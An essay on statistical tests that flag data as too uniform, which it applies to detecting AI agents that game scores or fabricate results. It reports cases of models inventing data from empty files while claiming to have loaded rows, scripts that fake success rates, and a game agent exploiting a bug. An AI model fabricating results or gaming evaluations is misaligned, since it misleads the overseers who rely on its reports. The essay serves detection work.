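In a randomized trial, researchers assign patients to groups by chance, so any difference between the groups in age, weight or blood pressure before treatment must be due to chance, and some difference should exist. In 2012 the anesthesiologist John Carlisle used this fact to examine trials by Yoshitaka Fujii and found the groups improbably well matched. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* (Klang and Olsson, 2026) reports that an investigation led to the retraction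 of 172 of Fujii's papers.

In the current form of Carlisle's method, the analyst takes each variable measured before treatment and calculates the p-value for the difference between groups in two or three ways, including simulation. The analyst subtracts each p-value from 1 and keeps the result closest to 0.5, which is the least suspicious. Stouffer's method then combines the results for all the variables into one value for the trial. It converts them to z-scores (distances from the expected value, measured in standard errors), adds those up, divides by the square root of their number, and converts the answer back to a value between 0 and 1. A combined value near 0 means that the groups are too similar, and one near 1 means that they are too different.

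The method treats the variables as independent, although many are not. Proschan and Shaw (2020), in *Diagnosing fraudulent baseline data in clinical trials*, show how much this matters with one of Fujii's trials, in which 24 dogs each received one of three doses of a sedative. They compared two dose groups on eight measurements, converted each difference to a z-score, and added the squares. The sum was 0.26, whereas chance alone would give 8 on average.

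If the eight measurements are independent, the probability of such a small sum is about 0.00001. If every pair has a correlation of 0.9, which Proschan and Shaw consider unrealistically high, the probability is 0.0055. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.14, because eight matching measurements are then no more surprising than one. With 25 measurements and a correlation of 0.5 between them, ignoring the correlation raises a test's false-alarm rate from the intended 5% to 31%.

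Klang and Olsson applied Carlisle's method to 568 trials from all areas of medicine. It rated 45 of them (7.9%) as too similar, compared with the 5% expected by chance. When they assumed a correlation of 0.4 between variables, the share fell to 3.3%. Confusion between standard errors and standard deviations could explain nine of the 45. Carlisle's survey of 5,087 trials, *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), also lists stratified allocation, a legitimate procedure for balancing the groups, as a possible cause of unusual results.

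One remedy is to compare p-values with those found in real data instead of assuming that all values are equally likely. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* uses p-values from a large number of authentic trials as its reference. But even a sound test cannot identify the cause of an anomaly. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* advises against suggesting fraud on the basis of published data alone, because only an investigation can distinguish it from honest error.

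For agents, the closest equivalent to a trial's groups is a set of batches of runs that should differ only by chance. An evaluator could compare the batches' average scores, steps, tool calls and running times. These measures will be strongly correlated, since a long run tends to have more of everything. An evaluator with the full records can shuffle whole runs between batches many times and count how often the shuffled batches match as closely as the originals did, which avoids having to guess the correlation. Batches that match too well may contain copied logs or reused seeds. The comparison will not detect an exploit that works equally well in every batch, because shuffling the runs would leave the batches just as similar.

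### P-values that are too large

People who invent data sometimes have to show that something had no effect, for example that men and women responded equally to a treatment. If there is no effect, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. A fabricator who doesn't know this may produce only large p-values.

Fisher's method for combining $k$ p-values calculates $-2\sum \ln p_i$, which becomes large when many of the p-values are small. The reversed Fisher method becomes large when many of them are close to 1:

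$$\chi^2_{2k} = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\left(1-\frac{p_i-t}{1-t}\right)$$

The threshold $t$ restricts the test to p-values above a chosen level, usually 0.05, so it includes only nonsignificant results. The fraction rescales those values to run from 0 to 1. With honest data and no true effects, the total follows a chi-square distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. A large total is suspicious, so the analyst uses the upper tail. For example, p-values of 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.97 give a total of about 21 with eight degrees of freedom, and the probability of a total at least that large is about 0.007.

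The method requires independent p-values from correctly specified tests. If an analyst runs a one-sided test in the wrong direction, a real effect will produce p-values close to 1. Tests of how well a model fits its data can also produce many large p-values for innocent reasons.

An evaluator could apply the reversed Fisher method when a research agent reports that its control checks found no difference. If the agent ran twenty independent checks, about ten of the p-values should be below 0.5. If all twenty are above 0.8, the agent may have made them up.

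### The Test of Insufficient Variance

Researchers can also make results too regular by leaving some out. *The Test of Insufficient Variance (TIVA)* (Schimmack, 2014) describes a way to detect this in a set of significant findings, using z-scores converted from each study's p-value. If researchers repeat the same study with the same sample size, sampling error gives the z-scores a variance of 1. The variance is higher if the studies have different true effects or sample sizes. A variance well below 1 therefore suggests that some results are missing or altered. For example, if each study has a 50% chance of reaching significance and researchers publish only the significant results, the variance of the published z-scores falls to 0.36.

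The test multiplies the observed variance by $k-1$, where $k$ is the number of z-scores, and finds the lower-tail probability from a chi-square distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. Schimmack applied it to a 2011 article by Daryl Bem that reported evidence of precognition. The article's ten z-scores had a variance of 0.19, which gave a chi-square of 1.75 and a probability of .005.

Differences between studies can hide missing results by raising the variance. Jerry Brunner, a statistician who commented on Schimmack's article, added that the test rarely flags studies powerful enough to find their effects reliably. Most of their results are significant anyway, so leaving out the rest changes little. Low variance also doesn't show what caused it. Replication Index's *P-Hacking Preregistered Studies Can Be Detected* reports a p-value of .002 for seven preregistered experiments, but cautions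 that this does not show how the pattern arose or that the findings are false.

Schimmack made a serious error in an early use of the test, on six results from a well-known article about whether stereotypes affect women's performance in mathematics. Their z-scores ranged from 1.96 to 2.47, with a variance of about 0.04. He reported a chi-square of 105 and a probability below 1 in 10¹⁵. In a 2016 correction to Replication Index's *Why are Stereotype-Threat Effects on Women’s Math Performance Difficult to Replicate?*, he explained that he had inverted the ratio of observed to expected variance. The correct chi-square is about 0.19, and the probability is 1 in 1,309.

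The corrected result is still unusual, but the original overstated the evidence by a factor of nearly a trillion or more. Testing the inverted formula on simulated honest data would have revealed the mistake, because with six z-scores from honest data and a 1% alarm threshold, it would raise a false alarm about 11% of the time.

An evaluator could apply TIVA to a developer's published comparisons between a new agent and an old one, to check whether the developer left out unfavorable ones. The evaluator could also use it to check whether an agent's own scores vary less than honest scores, by converting each score to a z-score using the mean and standard deviation of honest work on the same task. Unlike Simonsohn's test, this second version could catch an exploit that gives constant scores, because the expected variation comes from honest work rather than from the suspect agent. But it requires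 an accurate honest baseline and independent runs. If the baseline standard deviation is twice what it should be, an honest agent's z-scores will have a variance of only 0.25 instead of 1.

### Results that are too close to a straight line

In some fabricated data, the pattern of averages across groups is too regular. *Fake-Data Colada* (Leif and Uri, 2014) examined a psychology paper with 12 studies, each with a low, a control and a high group. In every study, the control group's average was almost exactly halfway between the other two. Even if the true effect were perfectly linear, the control average should miss the midpoint by chance with only about 20 people per group.

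For each study, they measured the distance between the control average and the midpoint as a share of the distance between the high and low averages:

$$\left|\frac{(\text{High}+\text{Low})/2-\text{Control}}{\text{High}-\text{Low}}\right|$$

If the averages are 0, 61 and 100, the control misses the midpoint of 50 by 11% of the full distance. In the suspect paper, the average miss was 2.3%. With groups and effects of the reported size, chance alone should produce an average miss of about 16%. Leif and Uri simulated the paper 100,000 times, assuming the true control average was exactly at the midpoint, and never got a result as linear as the published one. A whistleblower's earlier report used a different calculation and put the probability below 1 in 179 million.

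The effect sizes were also too similar from study to study, and again none of the 100,000 simulations matched that similarity. The two measures were uncorrelated in the simulations, so they provided separate evidence. A university committee concluded that misconduct had occurred, but the paper's author denied it.

Replication Index offers a more innocent explanation. The author said he had run other studies and reported only the best. If both the high and low groups had to differ significantly from the control group, selection would favor effects just large enough to reach significance, and the two differences would tend to be similar. Leif and Uri reject selection as an explanation because it typically produces p-values just under .05, while all those in the paper were below .0008. But their p-values were for the overall difference among three groups, while Replication Index considered each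 comparison with the control group. It calculated that 3 of 18 such comparisons were not significant.

An agent might produce the same pattern by filling in a measurement that it never took. Suppose it is asked to test a program at low, medium and high memory settings, but it runs only the low and high tests and reports the midpoint of their results as the medium result. One such result would prove little, but a dozen would be suspicious if the real measurements were noisy. The evaluator would need to know how much noise to expect and that each setting had its own independent runs. If the program's performance hardly varies between runs and rises in a straight line with memory, an honest agent would also report the midpoint every time.

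## How well these tests separate fabricated data from real data

Tests for low variation helped to expose fabricated data in the cases of Fujii, Sanna and Smeesters, but those cases don't show how often the tests miss fabrication or cast suspicion on honest researchers. Measuring those errors requires data sets already known to be real or fabricated. In *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools*, Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues (2019) therefore paid researchers to fabricate data sets and compared them with genuine data on the same effects.

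### Invented averages and standard deviations

Their first study used the anchoring effect, in which a number mentioned in a question pulls people's answers toward it. The 39 participants, all psychology researchers, invented results for four anchoring experiments on topics such as the height of Mount Everest and the number of babies born each day in the United States. Each experiment had four groups of 25 people, divided by sex and by whether they saw a low or a high number. Participants made up an average and a standard deviation for each group. The results had to show an effect of the anchor but not of sex, and a spreadsheet showed immediately whether they did.

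Participants could claim a $30 gift card, and the three whose fabrications were hardest to detect could win another $50. They knew that the researchers would test their data statistically, but not how. The genuine data came from 36 laboratories in Many Labs, a replication project that had run the same four experiments.

The main measure of success was the AUROC, the probability that a test rates a randomly chosen fabricated data set as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect test scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The results below come from *Contributions towards understanding and building sustainable science* (Hartgerink, 2020), a doctoral thesis that includes the study. The last two columns show how many data sets each test flagged at the 1% level.

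| Test | AUROC | Fabricated sets flagged | Genuine sets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All variances together, standard deviation | 0.264 | 0 of 39 | 0 of 36 |
| All variances together, range | 0.544 | 39 of 39 | 36 of 36 |
| Variances within matching groups, standard deviation | 0.761 | 9 of 39 | 0 of 36 |
| Variances within matching groups, range | 0.827 | 9 of 39 | 0 of 36 |
| Reversed Fisher, effect of sex | 0.501 | 12 of 39 | 6 of 36 |
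| Reversed Fisher, interaction of sex and anchor | 0.516 | 11 of 39 | 8 of 36 |
| Unusually large anchoring effects | 0.734 to 0.755 | no threshold | no threshold |

The researchers had preregistered the analysis in the first two rows, meaning they had publicly committed to it in advance. It tested whether all 16 variances in a data set were too similar, which assumed that they had the same true value. That was unrealistic, because guesses about a mountain's height and a country's births have very different spreads. The AUROC was 0.264, so the genuine data scored as more suspicious than the fabricated data in about 74% of pairs.

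The test in the second row measures similarity by the gap between the largest and smallest variances, and it flagged every data set. Hartgerink attributes such failures to the mistaken assumption that the true variances are equal. That explanation seems incomplete, because unequal true variances should widen the gap and make a test for excessive similarity less likely to flag the data.

After seeing these results, the researchers tried versions that compared variances only between groups whose variances should be similar, such as men and women who saw the same anchor in the same experiment. This raised the AUROC to 0.761 or 0.827, depending on the measure of similarity. Both measures flagged the same nine of the 39 fabricated sets and none of the 36 genuine ones. With so few genuine sets, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 8%.

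These better results were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than a successful preregistered test would have been. The researchers tried 14 ways of grouping the variances, each with two measures of similarity. They had a sound statistical reason for preferring matching groups, but they recognized it only after the original test failed.

The published confidence intervals also look too narrow. The thesis gives a 95% interval of 0.733 to 0.788 for the AUROC of 0.761. A standard formula applied to the 39 fabricated and 36 genuine data sets gives about 0.65 to 0.87, roughly four times as wide. The calculation may have counted each data set 16 times, once for each variance. With the wider intervals, the results don't establish whether the variance test or the effect-size test was better.

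The reversed Fisher method, which tests for too many large p-values, was no better than guessing. It also flagged 17% and 22% of the genuine data sets at a threshold that should have flagged 1%. The method requires the p-values within a data set to be independent, and Hartgerink notes that they may not have been. The method had helped to expose earlier frauds, but in those cases it was applied to patterns across results, such as averages that were too close to a straight line. Participants in this study could see their p-values in the spreadsheet and adjust them. Combining the method with variance tests gave AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68.

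### Effects that are too large

The simplest successful test was based on the size of the anchoring effect rather than on variation. Hartgerink measured the effect as a correlation, where 0 means the anchor made no difference and 1 means it completely determined the answers. The median was 0.89 in the fabricated data and 0.66 in the genuine data. In each experiment, more than half of the fabricated effects were larger than all 36 genuine ones.

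Eleven participants said they had used a random number generator. Their fabricated effects were harder to distinguish from real ones, with an average AUROC of 0.604 across the four experiments, compared with 0.797 for the 28 who had not used one. The gap was smaller for the best variance test, which scored 0.78 for those who used a generator and 0.845 for those who did not. But the participants chose their own methods, so those who used a generator may also have known more about statistics. Both groups were also small, and the difference for the variance test could easily be due to chance.

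### Invented raw data

In the second study, 28 participants made up results for individual people instead of group averages. The results were supposed to come from the Stroop task, in which people name the color a word is printed in and are slower when the word names a different color, such as "red" printed in blue. Each participant invented an average response time and a standard deviation for each of 25 people, both for matching and for mismatching colors. Participants received 100 euros each, and the three whose data were hardest to detect received another 100. They also explained their methods in interviews. The researchers compared the invented data with 21 genuine sets from a later Many Labs project.

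Few participants were specialists. The researchers first invited 80 people who had published on the Stroop task, but only two took part, so they recruited the rest from psychology departments at Dutch universities. Specialists might have produced more realistic data.

The variance test compared the 25 standard deviations within each condition and separated the fabricated data sets from the genuine ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. However, every data set had a p-value of 0.006 or less, so the usual 1% threshold would have flagged all 21 genuine sets. The ranking was useful only because the researchers had genuine data for comparison. They again used the range measure, which in the first study had also flagged every genuine set when they analyzed all the variances together.

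Large effects were almost as good a sign of fabrication, with an AUROC of 0.981. Only three of the 28 fabricated effects fell within the range of the genuine ones. Random number generators made no consistent difference this time, although 19 participants used them, possibly because a generator imitates only the distribution its user specifies. Someone who gives 25 imaginary people the same true spread will get standard deviations that are too similar, because real people differ in how much their response times vary.

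Hartgerink and colleagues advise against using these tests widely or automatically, because fabricated data may be irregular in one respect and normal in another. They recommend comparing suspect data with genuine data on the same topic.

### Retracted papers

People who fabricate data for a paid study may behave differently from people who do it to advance their careers. In the master's thesis *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, Crone (2025) compared 70 psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 similar papers, mostly from the same journals and years.

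Effects were again larger in the retracted papers, with a median Cohen's *d* of 0.95, compared with 0.57 in the others. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Crone could compare 36 retracted papers individually with their own controls, and 19 had significantly larger effects. The thesis doesn't give a false-alarm rate for the same comparison on honest papers. Large effects may also have helped attract the attention that led to some retractions, in which case the sample would exaggerate how well the method works.

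Three other methods failed:

- The reversed Fisher method flagged none of the retracted papers and 3.09% of the controls. Crone used software to extract the p-values, which may have included some from tests where the method doesn't apply.
- GRIM checks whether a reported average is arithmetically possible. For example, the average of 20 whole numbers must be a multiple of 0.05, so it cannot be 3.47. About 98% of the averages passed in both groups.
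- GRIMMER extends the check to standard deviations. The pass rates were 97.6% for retracted papers and 98.5% for controls.

Minor errors in reported p-values affected 5.87% of the statistical tests in the retracted papers, compared with 9.27% in the controls. Crone suggests that people who fabricate data may take more care to avoid suspicion.

Crone did not test variance analysis, because it would have required a separate simulation for each of more than 420 papers. The systematic evidence for variance tests therefore comes only from the two controlled studies, whereas the evidence for large effects also includes real misconduct cases.

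### Exploits produce real scores

The participants in these studies invented numbers, whereas an agent that exploits a flaw in its scoring receives real scores from its grader. The AUROC of 0.827 for detecting fabricated anchoring data therefore does not measure how well low variance would detect a gaming agent.

The assumption of equal true variances, which spoiled the preregistered test, could cause similar trouble with agents. The variance of pass/fail scores depends on the pass rate, so an evaluator who tests whether variances are too similar should not assume that easy and difficult tasks have the same true variance. The ordinary difference between their variances could hide suspicious similarity elsewhere.

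An evaluator can also rank a suspect agent by consistency against agents known to be honest, as in the second study, instead of relying on a theoretical p-value. If 21 comparable honest agents have taken the same test, another honest agent has a 1 in 22 chance of being the most consistent. With so few agents for comparison, even the most extreme rank is only moderate evidence.

For agents, the closest equivalent of an effect that is too large is a score that is too high. A check for extreme scores would have flagged the Q\*bert network that exploited a bug, which a check for low variance would have missed. But a high score is more ambiguous than a large Stroop effect. The size of the Stroop effect is fairly stable, while agents keep improving, so a record score may be a real advance.

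### Agents that invent numbers

The fabrication studies apply more directly when an agent reports results it never measured. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven language models research tasks they could not complete honestly. In three of the tasks, the data file was empty, and all seven models generated artificial data instead of reporting that the analysis was impossible, although some disclosed that they had done so. In one undisclosed case, Claude 4.6 Sonnet reported loading 2,400 rows from a file that contained only column headings, then wrote a maintenance schedule for machines that were not in the file.

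Numbers that models invent without running code often fail statistical checks. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, Zhao, Du and Wang (2026) asked 11 models to draw random numbers from 15 distributions. When a model wrote 1,000 numbers in one response, the median pass rate was 7%. When each number came from a separate request, 10 of the 11 models failed on every distribution. A sample can fail for many reasons, so these results do not show that the numbers varied too little.

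*TAB-AUDIT* (Huang, Peng and Qu, 2026) provides more direct evidence of excessive regularity. It compares tables of results from real papers on language processing with tables that language models invented. In GPT-4o's tables, the most common value made up 20% of the numbers on average, compared with 11% in real tables. The numbers rose or fell steadily from top to bottom in 42% of GPT-4o's columns, compared with 19% of the real ones.

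A detector that combined such features with others had an AUROC of 0.987 on papers by GPT-4o. It may have relied heavily on layout, because layout features alone, such as the number of rows and columns, had an AUROC of 0.963. The detector was much less useful on papers by a newer model, GPT-5.2. Its AUROC fell only to 0.883, but at a false-alarm rate of about 5%, the share of fabricated papers it caught fell from 93% to 22%. A detector with a good AUROC can therefore perform poorly at the low false-alarm rates an investigator would need.

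An agent that can run code can also generate its own noise. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to check numerical claims in 144 AI-generated papers against the accompanying code, and classified 21.2% of the claims as fabricated. One paper reported a success rate of 85.5 ± 4.5%, but its script had set the rate to 0.85 and added random noise instead of measuring how often the system succeeded.

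Simonsohn's test would probably not flag numbers from a script like this. If the script adds fresh noise of the same strength in every setting, the standard deviations will differ by about as much as they would by chance. Comparing the numbers with real experiments could still reveal the fabrication if real results vary more in some settings than in others.

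## Working out how much an honest agent should vary

A lower-tail test compares the spread of an agent's scores with an honest baseline, the spread that honest work should produce. If the baseline is too wide, honest agents will look suspiciously steady. The simplest formula for pass/fail tasks makes the baseline too wide because it ignores differences in difficulty between tasks.

### Why unequal tasks make totals steadier

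Suppose an agent attempts $n$ tasks and passes task $i$ with probability $p_i$. If the results are independent, the variance of the number of passes is $\sum p_i(1-p_i)$, the same formula that applied to DeepSWE-preview's solved issues.

An evaluator who knows only the average pass rate, $\bar p$, might treat all the tasks as equally hard. This gives the pooled binomial variance, $n\bar p(1-\bar p)$. The two formulas are related because $\sum p_i = n\bar p$ and $\sum p_i^2 = n\bar p^2 + \sum(p_i-\bar p)^2$. Subtracting the second sum from the first gives

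$$\mathrm{Var} = \sum p_i(1-p_i) = n\bar p(1-\bar p) - \sum (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

The last term is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. The pooled formula is therefore correct if every task has the same pass rate, and gives too large a value otherwise.

Suppose an honest agent attempts 100 tasks. It passes 50 of them with probability 0.98 and the other 50 with probability 0.10, so its average pass rate is 0.54. The pooled variance is 100 × 0.54 × 0.46 = 24.84, which gives a standard deviation of 4.98 passes. Each task's pass rate differs from the average by 0.44, so 100 × 0.44² = 19.36 must be subtracted from the pooled variance. The true variance is therefore 5.48, and the true standard deviation is 2.34 passes.

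Suppose an evaluator runs this agent on the whole benchmark ten times and applies a lower-tail chi-square test at the 1% level. With ten totals, the test flags an agent when its observed variance is less than 23% of the pooled baseline. This agent's true variance is 22% of that baseline, so the test would flag it about 60% of the time instead of 1%.

The pooled formula would be right if each run of the benchmark used a new random sample of tasks. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang (2025) calls variation from selecting different questions "data noise" and variation from getting different answers to the same question "prediction noise". Repeating a fixed benchmark produces only prediction noise, but published error bars often include both. Wang notes that the confidence intervals in Meta's Llama 3 report do not separate the two. Such intervals therefore don't show how much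 scores will vary when the same benchmark is repeated.

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 100 attempts at each of 20 tasks with random pass rates between 0 and 1. After the first 20 attempts at each task, the average pass rate had a standard error of 7.3 percentage points as an estimate of performance on all tasks of that kind. Run-to-run noise alone accounted for a standard error of only 2.0 points.

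Real agents, including DeepSWE-preview, also vary less than the pooled formula predicts. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each, and the standard deviation was below the pooled value in all 12. It was 0.7 percentage points for Qwen3-32B on the minimal scaffold, compared with a pooled value of 1.66, and 1.1 for Devstral-2, compared with 2.15. On average, the observed variance was 49% of the pooled variance. Adding up the 12 chi-squares, as Fisher did for Mendel's experiments, gives about 53 with 108 degrees of freedom. If the pooled baseline were correct, the probability of a total this low would be about two in a million, which is lower than the probability Fisher found for Mendel's results.

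The ratio might be close to a half, because Wang found that the pass rates of individual questions on many benchmarks roughly follow a beta distribution with parameters $\bar p$ and $1-\bar p$. This distribution is U-shaped, so the model nearly always passes some questions and nearly always fails others. Its variance is $\bar p(1-\bar p)/2$, so differences between questions make up half the pooled variance and run-to-run noise makes up the rest. An evaluator who has only an average score could therefore start with half the pooled variance as a rough baseline for run-to-run noise.

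### How many runs the test needs

The table shows how often a 1% lower-tail test raises an alarm when the true variance is a given fraction of the baseline. It assumes the scores, or the benchmark totals, are normally distributed and independent.

| Runs | True variance 50% of baseline | True variance 25% of baseline | The honest agent above (22%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4% | 12% | 15% |
| 10 | 10% | 50% | 60% |
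| 20 | 30% | 95% | 98% |

The middle column gives the test's power, which is the probability that it detects the drop in variance when the baseline is correct and an exploit has cut the variance to a quarter of that baseline. Five runs are clearly too few. If the variance is half the baseline, an evaluator needs about 50 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the drop.

The last column contains only false alarms, and more runs make them more frequent. The test measures how far the variance falls below the baseline, so more data cannot correct a baseline that is too high. Hartgerink's first study of fabricated data had a similar problem because it treated unequal variances as equal.

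A constant exploit has zero variance and will always set off the alarm if honest scores vary continuously. But on pass/fail scores, an honest agent can easily have zero variance too, by passing every time. An agent with a 90% pass rate on a task will pass ten times in a row 35% of the time. Ten passes out of ten are compatible with any true pass rate above about 74%, at 95% confidence. Milletarì and Kundu similarly point out that the usual standard error formula gives zero after a perfect record, even though the true pass rate may be below 100%.

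### Building a better baseline

The most direct improvement is to estimate the variance of each task separately. If an agent passes a task $C$ times in $N$ attempts, the obvious estimate is $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, where $\hat p = C/N$. On average, this is $(N-1)/N$ times the true variance, so with two attempts it is half the true value. Multiplying by $N/(N-1)$ removes the bias.

Two common reliability measures give the corrected total directly. Pass@1 is the average pass rate, and pass^2 is the average probability of passing a task twice in two attempts. Since pass@1 is the average of $p$ and pass^2 is the average of $p^2$, the variance of the total is

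$$n\,(\text{pass@1} - \text{pass\^{}2})$$

For the 100-task agent, pass^2 is 0.4852, and 100 × (0.54 − 0.4852) = 5.48, as before. Milletarì and Kundu give the unbiased estimator of pass^2 for a task, $C(C-1)/[N(N-1)]$. Squaring the observed pass rate instead would overestimate pass^2 and make the baseline too small.

Per-task results also give a much more precise estimate than a few totals do. In a simulation of 100 questions answered five times each, Wang found that the variance of the estimate was about 500 times larger using the five totals than using the per-question results. The per-task method assumes that chance affects each question separately. That is true of the random choices a model makes while answering, but not of the random seed used to train it, which can affect many answers at once.

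The baseline cannot come from the suspect agent alone. If an exploit makes the agent pass every task every time, its own pass rates imply zero variance, which matches what the evaluator will observe, so the comparison reveals nothing unusual. The agent's own pass rates can still show whether its total scores vary less than its results on individual tasks imply. This would happen if someone fixed the total in advance, for example by discarding any run of the benchmark that did not score close to 80%.

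To detect an exploit, the evaluator needs pass rates from trusted reference agents, such as agents whose transcripts people have checked or agents tested on a version of the benchmark with the loophole closed. Wang's comparisons support using references similar in ability to the suspect, because models with similar overall accuracy tended to do similarly on individual questions. But if the suspect owes its high score to an exploit, matching on that score would select references that are too good and therefore vary too little. It would be better to match on a score from a separate test that the suspect is unlikely to have gamed.

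Reference agents should also use the same settings as the suspect, including temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of code reasoning, Wang found that prediction noise was larger than data noise at temperature 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, although their total hardly changed. Temperature can also change the average score. Bjarnason and colleagues found that DeepSWE-preview on the minimal scaffold solved 31.4% of the issues at temperature 1.0 but 20.4% at temperature 0.

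When a language model grades the agent, some of the variation in scores also comes from the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) found that ignoring these choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Since variance is the square of the standard error, the estimated variance was only 9% to 22% of the full variance. An honest agent graded by one fixed judge could therefore look far too consistent compared with a baseline that mixes several judges and prompts.

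Estimating the baseline from a reference agent weakens the test because the estimate is uncertain. If the evaluator compares ten totals from the suspect with ten from a reference, the right test uses the ratio of the two sample variances. When the suspect's true variance is a quarter of the reference's, this test has about 34% power at the 1% level, compared with 50% if the baseline were known exactly. Using the reference's per-task results recovers most of the lost power.

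Resampling avoids the need for a formula, and works for scores that are not pass/fail:

1. For each task, draw one recorded score at random from the reference agent's runs.
2. Add up the scores to make one simulated total.
3. Repeat until there are as many simulated totals as the suspect has real ones, and calculate their variance.
4. Do all of this 10,000 times and set the alarm at the value that only 1% of the simulated variances fall below.

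With $N$ recorded runs per task, the simulated variances are too small by a factor of $(N-1)/N$, so the evaluator should multiply them by $N/(N-1)$. The evaluator should also resample related tasks as a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples each question together with all its paraphrases, because paraphrases of one question are not independent.

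That paper's method also includes a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any apparent difference must be a false alarm. An evaluator can check a consistency alarm the same way, by collecting new runs from a reference agent and testing them as if they came from the suspect agent. If an alarm set to a 1% false alarm rate goes off in 10% of many such trials, the baseline is too wide or the runs are not independent.

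Wang ran a null test by comparing models that differed only in their random training seed. Significant differences between them were rarer than chance predicts on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, but more common than chance predicts on another benchmark.

### Shared seeds, caches and state

All these calculations assume that each run is independent. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) tried to ensure this in an experiment with question-answering agents. Every run used a separate request to the model with a new random seed, and the search tools read from a fixed set of documents. A database that earlier runs could modify would have broken the assumption. Mehta could not rule out that the model providers cached prompts, but caching should make responses faster without changing their content.

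A cache that stores answers is a more serious problem. Suppose it returns every result twice, so that ten apparent runs contain only five separate results. The expected sample variance falls by only 11%, but the false-alarm rate of a 1% test rises to almost 10%, because five results are much more likely than ten to be close together by chance. If all ten runs share one stored answer, the variance is zero.

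Transcripts can expose this kind of duplication. Bjarnason and colleagues report that pairs of DeepSWE-preview runs on the minimal scaffold typically diverged by the fifth token at temperature 1.0, and by the 56th even at temperature 0. Two long transcripts that match exactly would suggest a cache, a shared seed or a copied file.

Shared conditions within one run of the benchmark have the opposite effect. Suppose a slow server makes the 100-task agent lose five passes in a random half of its benchmark runs. By the mixture formula, this adds about 0.5 × 0.5 × 5² = 6.25 to the variance of the total, more than doubling it. The extra variance could hide an exploit that makes results on individual tasks steadier, so evaluators should check the spread of results on each task as well as the spread of the total.

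### Testing whether outputs depend on the task

Across-task sameness needs a different baseline. The evaluator wants to know whether an agent's outputs would look any different if the tasks had been swapped around. A permutation test answers this by swapping the labels:

1. Run the agent several times on each of several tasks that should call for different outputs.
2. Choose a measure of similarity between two outputs, such as the share of words they have in common.
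3. Calculate $T$, the average similarity between outputs for the same task minus the average similarity between outputs for different tasks.
4. Shuffle the task labels among the outputs at random and recalculate $T$. Do this $B$ times, for example 10,000.
5. Count the shuffles in which $T$ is at least as large as it was with the real labels. If there are $b$ of them, the p-value is $(b+1)/(B+1)$.

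If the outputs depend on the task, the real labels will give a larger $T$ than nearly all the shuffled ones, and the p-value will be small. For the program that always returns an empty list, every pair of outputs is identical, so $T$ is zero however the labels are shuffled and the p-value is 1. The test also works on agents whose outputs vary between attempts but no longer depend on the task, as in template collapse. Same-task consistency would look normal in those agents.

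A large p-value in this test is suspicious, but it could also mean that the test had too little data. With two tasks and three runs of each, there are only ten distinct ways to divide the six outputs, so the p-value cannot fall much below 0.1 even if the agent does each task perfectly. The evaluator should apply the test to an honest reference agent with the same number of runs and compare the two values of $T$, because the suspect's result is informative only if the reference clearly passes.

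An exploit can also pass the test by copying details from the prompt. A made-up summary that repeats the input file's name will differ between tasks even if the rest is the same stock text. Removing words that appear in the prompt before measuring similarity helps. Outputs can also differ because of how the evaluator collected them, for example if the agent did one task before a software update and another after it. The evaluator should run every task under both versions and shuffle labels only within each version. Paraphrases of one question should share a label.

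### The suspiciously similar polls of 2024

An innocent procedure can make results too consistent, as a dispute about election polls shows. Before the 2024 US presidential election, polls in the seven swing states agreed remarkably closely. Some analysts suspected herding, in which pollsters adjust unusual results to match other polls. Prospect's *US election 2024* reports that the poll analyst Nate Silver put the probability of such close agreement at one in 9.5 trillion, but it disputes his argument.

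NBC10 Boston's *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024) compared 321 swing-state polls with what random sampling should produce. The polls averaged 863 respondents. In a tied race, about 11% of polls that size should show a tie after rounding, and about 10% should show a lead of more than five points. In the real polls, 21% showed a tie and only 3% showed a lead of more than five points. The share showing a lead of one point or less was less unusual, at 39% compared with an expected 32%. The article discussed herding but considered it a less likely explanation than pollsters weighting their samples by party or by how people said they had voted in 2020.

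Weighting reduces variation for the same reason that unequal task difficulty does. In *Herding, or judgment?*, Sam Wang (2024) simulated an electorate that was 45% Democratic-leaning, 45% Republican-leaning and 10% independent, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5 of voting for the Democrat. In a simple random sample, the result varies partly because the sample may contain too many people from one party. Weighting each group to its known share of the electorate removes that source of variation, and in the simulation it noticeably narrowed the spread of results.

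The variance identity gives the size of the reduction. The variance per respondent is 0.25 before weighting, and differences between the groups account for 0.144, leaving 0.106. With 863 respondents, the standard deviation of the lead falls from 3.4 points to about 2.2. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, AAPOR (2025), found that the standard deviation within battleground states averaged 2.3 points in the final two weeks, down from 3.3 in 2020. The close match is partly luck, because Sam Wang chose simple numbers for illustration and real polls differ in other ways. But the calculation does show that ordinary weighting could produce a spread as narrow as the one that caused the suspicion.

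The task force also tested for herding directly. A pollster who copies others can copy only polls that are already public, so a herded poll should be closer to the previous week's average than to the following week's. The task force found no significant difference overall, and only one firm's polls were significantly closer to the earlier average. The test is less informative if every firm herds, because later polls would then stay close to the same average.

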